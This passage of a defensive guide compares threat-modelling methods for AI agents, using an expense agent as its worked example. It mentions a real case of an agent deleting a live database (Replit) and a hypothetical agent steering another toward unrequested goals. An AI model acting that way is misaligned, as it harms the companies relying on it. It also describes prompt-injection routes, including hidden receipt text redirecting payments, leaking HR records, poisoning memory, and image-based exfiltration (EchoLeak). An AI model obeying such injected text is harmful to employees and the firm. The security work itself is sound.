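The team should also check whether the bot can send data out even if it appears to have no tools. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot leaked data through an image in its answer, without an email tool. If the bot's chat window loads images from the web, the bot can leak data the same way, and the team should analyse it as a system that acts.

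The company owns the code around the expense agent's model and can change what the HR tool returns, so detailed work on those connections is worthwhile. The team has already narrowed OWASP's agentic list to the 13 threats that apply.

A coding agent with shell access can run any command its account permits. On a data-flow diagram, a single arrow from the agent to the shell could mean reading a file, installing a package or deleting a database. STRIDE assigns that arrow the same three candidate threats as any other. It is better to start from the worst losses, such as leaked keys, destroyed live data or malicious code in the company's product, and build an attack tree for each. Every tree also needs a branch for mistakes, since Replit's agent deleted a live database without an attacker.

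The trees also show which attacks remain possible after a restriction is added. A coding agent could leak keys through a web request, an upload to a public package library or a commit to a public project. Blocking all network access except to the site that hosts the company's code stops the web request and the upload but not the commit. MAESTRO's infrastructure layer is a useful supplement because it covers the container, the network rules and the keys. Listing forbidden commands is rarely worth the effort, because a shell offers many ways to do the same thing.

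When agents from several firms trade with each other, no firm can diagram the inside of another's system, so each should treat the others' agents as outside parties that could behave in any way. MAESTRO's ecosystem layer suits this case because Huang lists threats there that are missing from the other methods, including manipulated marketplaces and pricing, and agents that misstate their abilities. This judgement is based on coverage, since nobody has tested whether analysts find more threats in such a system when they use MAESTRO.

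In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe a company whose agent is about to pay $50,000 to what looks like a supplier's agent. An impostor could use a look-alike web address and still have a valid certificate, because the most common type proves only control of the address. A genuine supplier could also pass an audit and then quietly change its model. Their proposed service ties each agent to a verified domain name and each declared version to its own certificate. It would help against spoofing by establishing who an agent is, but they are clear that it does not establish whether the agent behaves well.

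STRIDE helps with the messages themselves, especially repudiation, because each firm needs proof of what the other ordered. Beck recommends also marking every link over which agents exchange goals. In his example, a coding agent comes to favour video games and persuades a calendar agent to schedule gaming sessions, although neither agent is malicious. Trading agents could avoid much of this risk by exchanging only fixed fields, such as price, quantity and delivery date.

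Each firm also needs limits on its own agent. If the limit were 10,000 euros a trade, for example, a misled agent could still lose 400,000 euros in 40 trades, so the firm needs a daily limit too.

### One job for each method

The methods work well together if each has one job:

1. Draw the system and use STRIDE where requests or data cross trust boundaries.
2. Take the OWASP threats that apply and ask where each could enter.
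3. Sort all the parts into MAESTRO's layers and look for anything missing.
4. Build PASTA attack trees for the two or three costliest outcomes.
5. Use AICM to find control objectives for the threats that need a safeguard, and write a testable requirement for each.

The steps that take the least work come first. OWASP's threats are easier to apply once the team has a diagram, and the team can't tell which outcomes need an attack tree until it has found some threats.

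For the expense agent, the STRIDE step would cover the outside parties, the agent itself and the nine flows that cross a boundary. The team should add the two memory flows, because text from outsiders passes through them. That makes 45 candidate threats instead of 73.

The shortcut omits 28 candidate threats, including tampering with the policy store, which determines what the agent pays. The layer check should recover this threat, because the policy store belongs in the data layer and someone has to ask who can edit it. The same check leads the team to the key in the agent's settings file, which is not on the diagram.

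Combining methods becomes a burden when a team runs every method in full. A team that has done the layer check on several releases and found nothing new can do it less often. If no auditor or customer wants a formal catalogue, the company can write its own requirements and tests without AICM.

### Merging duplicates on the expense agent

Using several methods produces several descriptions of the same threat. Many of the expense agent's entries start with hidden text in a receipt, but merging them all into one finding called "prompt injection" would go too far, because no single safeguard stops all of those threats.

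A better rule is to merge two entries if they lead to the same loss and the same safeguard would stop both. Here is the result for eleven entries:

| Merged finding | Original entries | Safeguard | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text sends a payment to an outside account | STRIDE: elevation of privilege on the agent. OWASP: T2. MAESTRO: tool misuse. PASTA: Path A. | The payment tool pays only the employee's own account | Payment tool engineer |
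| Hidden text puts a colleague's record in a reply | STRIDE: information disclosure on flow 2. OWASP: T3. MAESTRO: data leak across layers. PASTA: Path B. | The HR tool returns only the claimant's record | HR tool engineer |
| Hidden text plants a note that later helps a false claim | STRIDE: tampering with the memory store. OWASP: T1. MAESTRO: poisoned data. | Notes have fixed fields with no room for rules | Agent's developer |

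Goal manipulation (T6) is a cause of all three findings, so the team can record it under each one. The incomplete log (T8) should stay separate because it makes every fraud harder to investigate and none of the three safeguards would fix it.

The team should keep the original labels, because an auditor may look for an OWASP number and a consultant for a MAESTRO layer. The agentic-threat-modeling project's *Quick Reference* lists memory poisoning under both the model layer and the data layer, so an analyst who works through the layers will come across it twice. The project's *Templates* has one card per threat, with room to list several layers.

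Merging also prevents errors in the totals. If the team left the four entries for leaked records separate and gave each an expected loss of 40,000 euros a year, the total would be 160,000 euros a year.

### When to add LINDDUN or MITRE ATLAS

LINDDUN is a threat-modelling method for privacy. Its seven categories are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. A team should add it when a system handles personal data and people could suffer harm even if everyone follows the access rules.

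The expense agent is such a system. If an employee claims for parking near the same hospital every Tuesday, the agent's notes could reveal a course of treatment. LINDDUN's linking category would lead the team to this problem, but STRIDE's information disclosure category would not, because it concerns people without authorisation and the approver and the model provider may both have permission to read the claims. A simple response is to delete the place of purchase from the notes once the agent has paid the claim.

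LINDDUN and STRIDE can also conflict. An approver's ability to deny having approved a payment is a threat in STRIDE, while a person's inability to deny something can be a threat in LINDDUN. Accountability should take priority for an approver who spends the company's money, but not for an employee who uses a confidential bot to report misconduct.

Huang calls LINDDUN essential for privacy in agents but says teams must pair it with other methods, because it omits threats such as denial of service and poisoned data. He suggests adding privacy risks specific to machine learning, such as membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a model's training data included a certain person's data. A company that rents its model can do little about this risk except ask the provider.

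MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, similar in form to ATT&CK. It is most useful to a team that plans to test attack paths or watch for attacks, because testers can try each technique and defenders can look for it. A PASTA team could use it in stages 4 and 6. It adds less to a short design review, and it doesn't help with mistakes that don't involve an attacker.

### What companies say they do

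Bishop Fox, which sells threat modelling services, recommends STRIDE for a broad view of a system and MAESTRO for a closer look at the agent. Malloy writes that the perfect assessment is "the one that improves the environment", rather than the one that follows a framework most closely.

His combined threat model includes employees who make honest mistakes, other companies' AI systems and malicious people. For example, an employee who types 03/04 to mean 3 April might get a flight on 4 March. A team that looked only for attackers would miss this. But his travel agent is an illustration, and the article includes no results from clients.

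IriusRisk, which sells a threat-modelling tool and is now part of ThreatModeler, describes its approach in *MAESTRO* (2025). Users answer a questionnaire about each component and select the layers it belongs to. For a language model, the company's architect Jorge Esperón selects foundation models, data operations, evaluation and observability, and security and compliance. The tool then adds the typical threats for those layers and links them to ATLAS techniques and safeguards. This saves the analyst a lot of looking up, but the threats come from a library, so the analyst still has to work out what they mean for the system being modelled.

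Esperón regards MAESTRO as an addition to STRIDE and PASTA, consistent with Bishop Fox's advice. Both companies have a commercial interest in customers using more than one framework.

GoDaddy, which sells domain names, has published a MAESTRO analysis in the Agent Name Service draft. Courtney and colleagues discuss threats under nine headings, including impersonation, false registry entries and a compromised developer kit. One of the best entries concerns a risk in their own design, that the same company might run both the registry that approves agents and the log that is supposed to expose fraud. They propose publishing a fingerprint of the log on a ledger that neither the registry operator nor the log operator controls.

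The draft does not sort the threats by layer or rate them, so a reader can't tell what MAESTRO contributed. Huang co-wrote the draft, so it isn't independent support for the framework. GoDaddy also stands to gain from a system in which every agent needs a domain name.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that NVIDIA's framework "references heavily" OWASP's agentic guide. The influence shows in risk names such as memory poisoning, privilege compromise and agent communication poisoning. But the choice of tests looks more like PASTA, since Ghosh and colleagues start from the system's intended use, what it can do, where an attack could enter and the worst possible outcome.

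One test of an NVIDIA research assistant used 22 attack scenarios, with 21 attacks per scenario and five runs of each attack, for a total of 2,310 runs. The testers inserted malicious text directly into the search results instead of waiting for the assistant's search tool to find a malicious document, then checked three later points to see how far its effects had spread. This made it easier to tell which part of the system had stopped a failed attack.

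The expense agent's team could use this technique to put a false note into the agent's memory and measure how often the agent acts on it, then test separately how often a receipt can plant such a note. If a receipt plants a note in 10% of attempts and the agent acts on the note in half of later claims, each attempt has a 5% chance of affecting any given later claim. Knowing both rates also helps the team decide whether to restrict what the agent writes to memory or what it reads from it.

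None of these companies reports how many threats its approach missed.

### Signs that a threat model is failing

A threat model can look complete and still be useless. Four signs are easy to check:

- **The list would fit any agent.** Replace "expense agent" with "travel agent" and read the entries again. "An attacker manipulates the agent's goals" still makes sense, so it is too vague. "A hotel's receipt makes the agent fetch a colleague's HR record" does not, because it names the source, the tool and the loss.
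- **Threats have no owners.** "Security team" beside 40 entries is almost as bad as a blank. The owner should be a person who can change the component concerned.
- **Dozens of entries have no ranking.** Developers will fix the easy ones first. The team should pick the few with the largest losses and give reasons for accepting or postponing the rest.
- **The diagram is older than the tool list.** If the diagram dates from March and the company added a tool in June, nobody has analysed the current system.

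A ranking can also use the wrong measure. In the Cloud Security Alliance's article about scanning agents' code, Steven Leath and Huang describe a tool that generated 204 recommendations for one moderately complex agent. The tool ranked them by how many threats each would address, and encryption and better key storage covered nearly half. Encrypting the expense agent's stores would not stop its most damaging threat, because the agent has permission to read the records it leaks.

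### When to revise it

A team should revise its threat model whenever the agent gets a new tool, model, memory or permission, but it doesn't have to start again each time.

| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New tool | Add its flows to the diagram. Check what the agent can now combine. |
| New model or model version | Repeat the attack tests. The diagram may stay the same. |
| New memory | Follow each kind of note from whoever can influence it to every later use. |
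| New permission | Estimate the worst loss again and revisit the attack trees. |

The team's work grows faster than the number of tools. A calendar tool with one flow in each direction would raise the expense agent's combinations of incoming and outgoing flows from 42 to 7 × 8 = 56. The team would have to consider 14 new combinations, including one in which text in a meeting invitation causes a payment.

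Permission changes are easy to overlook because they may involve no new code. If a manager raises the approval limit from 500 to 2,000 euros on a settings page, the diagram stays the same, but the largest payment allowed without human approval quadruples.

### Checks in the build process

Some of this upkeep can be automated. Leath's open-source tool TITO (Threat In and Threat Out) reads a system's code, lists its components and data flows, and sorts the threats it finds by an extended version of STRIDE and by MAESTRO's layers. Developers can run it on each proposed change to see which threats are new or different. According to the project's page, Leathal1's *TITO*, the result is a pass, a warning or a failure, and a company can use it to block a change.

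Leath and Huang tried TITO on a representative agent that could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most serious threat was a familiar one, an exposed key to OpenAI's service. TITO also found that the agent passed a user's text to the model without checking it, and passed the model's output to the tools without checking permissions. Together, these flaws meant that a successful prompt injection would give an attacker control of the computer, access to the database and a way to send data out.

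Comparing the threats in each version with those in the last is more practical than blocking every release that has a critical finding. Leath and Huang write that every agent with access to tools has critical findings, so that rule would stop such an agent from ever being released. With a comparison, the team can review the existing threats once and then concentrate on those each change adds.

Leath and Huang say TITO covers MAESTRO's layers 1 to 3, because it reads only code. According to the project's page, it covers all seven layers, though the page gives several of them different names from Huang's. The page also lists keywords as part of how TITO classifies threats, and keywords might not reveal that an ordinary-looking function returns every employee's record.

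Neither source reports how many of TITO's findings are false or how many threats it misses. Leath and Huang say that teams using it show a "measurable behavioral shift", but they give no measurements. Leath also sells a professional version and consulting. He claims on his page that IriusRisk's product does not support MAESTRO, but IriusRisk says it does.

For the expense agent, a code scan could detect that a developer had added a tool, but not that a payment supplier had added a function for changing bank details, a provider had replaced its model, or an administrator had widened the agent's access to HR records, because these changes happen outside the company's code.

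The company can cover some of them with simple checks. It can store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and inputs, and suspend the tool if the fingerprint changes. It can request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and set an alert for changes to the agent's permissions. The fingerprint would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, which was in the tool's code, so the company also needs to pin the versions of tools it installs itself. For tools that a supplier runs, it has to rely on repeated tests and on limits to what the agent sends to those tools.
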